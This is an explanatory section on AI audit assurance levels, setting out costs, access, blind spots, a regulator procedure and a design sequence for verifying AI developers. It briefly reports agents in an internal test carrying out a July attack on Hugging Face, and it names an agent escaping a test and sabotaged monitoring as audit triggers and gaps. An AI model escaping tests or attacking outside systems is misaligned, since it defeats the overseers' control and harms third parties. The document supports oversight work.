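Fully investigating every developer would waste scarce staff on companies whose models can do little harm. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) let a regulator or customer ask for more assurance where more is at stake. The paper's cost figures are rough estimates. Its lead author works for AVERI, an audit research institute, and several co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, so many of the people behind the proposal would gain from more auditing.

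| Level | Duration and cost | Main access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
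| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access with all safeguards removable; internal records; interviews across the company | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything; constant monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion among several parties |
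| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and physical tests of hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in cryptography |

A high level does not mean a good result, since an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Higher levels also cover more of the company, because an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens:

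- The auditor examines the public product and misses a riskier internal model.
- The developer later changes a filter or adds a tool, so the tested settings no longer match those in use.
- Each part is safe alone, but the parts are dangerous together, as when software lets a cautious chatbot chain many actions.
- The public service is well defended, but thieves can reach the weights through the company's research systems.

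An AAL-1 audit can rule out few of these errors. It would probably have missed the July attack on Hugging Face, since the agents responsible were running in an internal test. At AAL-2, the auditor looks beyond a single system, repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one in use. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must fund the audit. AAL-4 combines several independently selected audit teams, attested hardware and probably government involvement. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

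They recommend AAL-1 for all developers of advanced models and AAL-2 soon for the leaders, for example companies that in the past year released a system within three months of the state of the art. They deliberately leave the rest open. A regulator could fill the gap with a simple procedure:

1. Start every covered developer at AAL-1.
2. Move it to AAL-2 if a model crosses a capability threshold, the company joins the leaders or an agent escapes a test.
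3. Choose some of the remaining developers for AAL-2 at random each year.
4. State the level and an expiry date on every published result.
5. Withdraw the result early if the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards in ways that the auditor did not allow for.

Choosing developers at random for deeper audits helps because a company that hides a dangerous ability at AAL-1 also hides the reason for a closer look. If the regulator picks one developer in four each year, a company that keeps up a deception for three years has about a 58% chance of facing at least one deeper audit, though that audit could still miss a careful fraud.

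Moving from a $450,000 audit to a $1 million one adds a modest $550,000. If there is a 2% chance of a serious flaw and the deeper audit is 20 percentage points more likely to find it, the extra money is worth spending when the flaw would cause more than about $138 million in harm ($550,000 ÷ 0.004). These probabilities are invented, and the calculation leaves out any delay. However, much of an AAL-2 audit examines the company's general practices, and the auditor can limit delay by doing that part between releases.

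A yearly audit, such as the one Illinois requires, works for things that change slowly, like who can stop a release, but models change too quickly for it. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026, and a single audit could have missed both. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the periodic audit for a company's management, adding a review after each major release or incident, and monitoring settings and behaviour automatically.

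The supply of capable auditors limits what any regulator can require. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. If a law required AAL-3 today, most of the resulting audits would be labelled AAL-3 without auditors having the access that level requires.

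### The order of decisions

Someone designing an arrangement can avoid much wasted work by making five decisions in order, because each one narrows the next.

1. Decide what has to be known. A question about what a model can do calls for a test, and a question about whether a company keeps its promises calls for records and interviews. Deciding this first prevents the designer from choosing an impressive technology that answers something else.
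2. List what has to stay secret, and from whom. Weights that must stay hidden from the evaluator point to an enclave or a proof. Questions that must stay hidden from the developer rule out its own servers and a proof that it computes itself.
3. Decide who has to be convinced. A company's own engineers may accept an internal test. A customer may want an outside auditor, and a rival government will want evidence that it can check for itself.
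4. Work out how long the release can wait. This sets the depth of the test before release, and the designer can move slower work to an earlier stage or between releases.
5. Establish who can act on a bad result, and how fast. That party needs the power to delay, restrict or refuse the model, and it has to receive the result while it can still use that power.

Three invented cases show how far the answers can differ.

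| Decision | A hospital buying a chatbot | A government worried about hacking | Two governments checking a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to be known | How often the model gives wrong advice | Whether it can take over a defended network | Whether either side is secretly training a banned model |
| What stays secret | Patient records, from the developer | Attack methods, from the developer; weights, from thieves | Each side's weights and designs, from the other |
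| Who has to be convinced | The hospital's doctors and its insurer | Ministers and the operators of power grids | Each government |
| How long release can wait | Months, as the old system still works | Weeks | There is no release date, so checks have to be continuous |
| Who can act | The hospital, by not buying | A regulator with power to restrict the model | Either government, by leaving the treaty |
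| What fits | A private tester using an enclave | A closed government test range, plus an AAL-2 audit of the company | AAL-4, which is not yet feasible |

The hospital has the easiest task because it can act on the answer itself. The government in the second case may complete the first four steps and then find that it has only a voluntary agreement, so the developer can release the model even after a bad result. In that case, the government should seek a legal power, or write the consequences of a bad result into a contract, before it spends months building the test.
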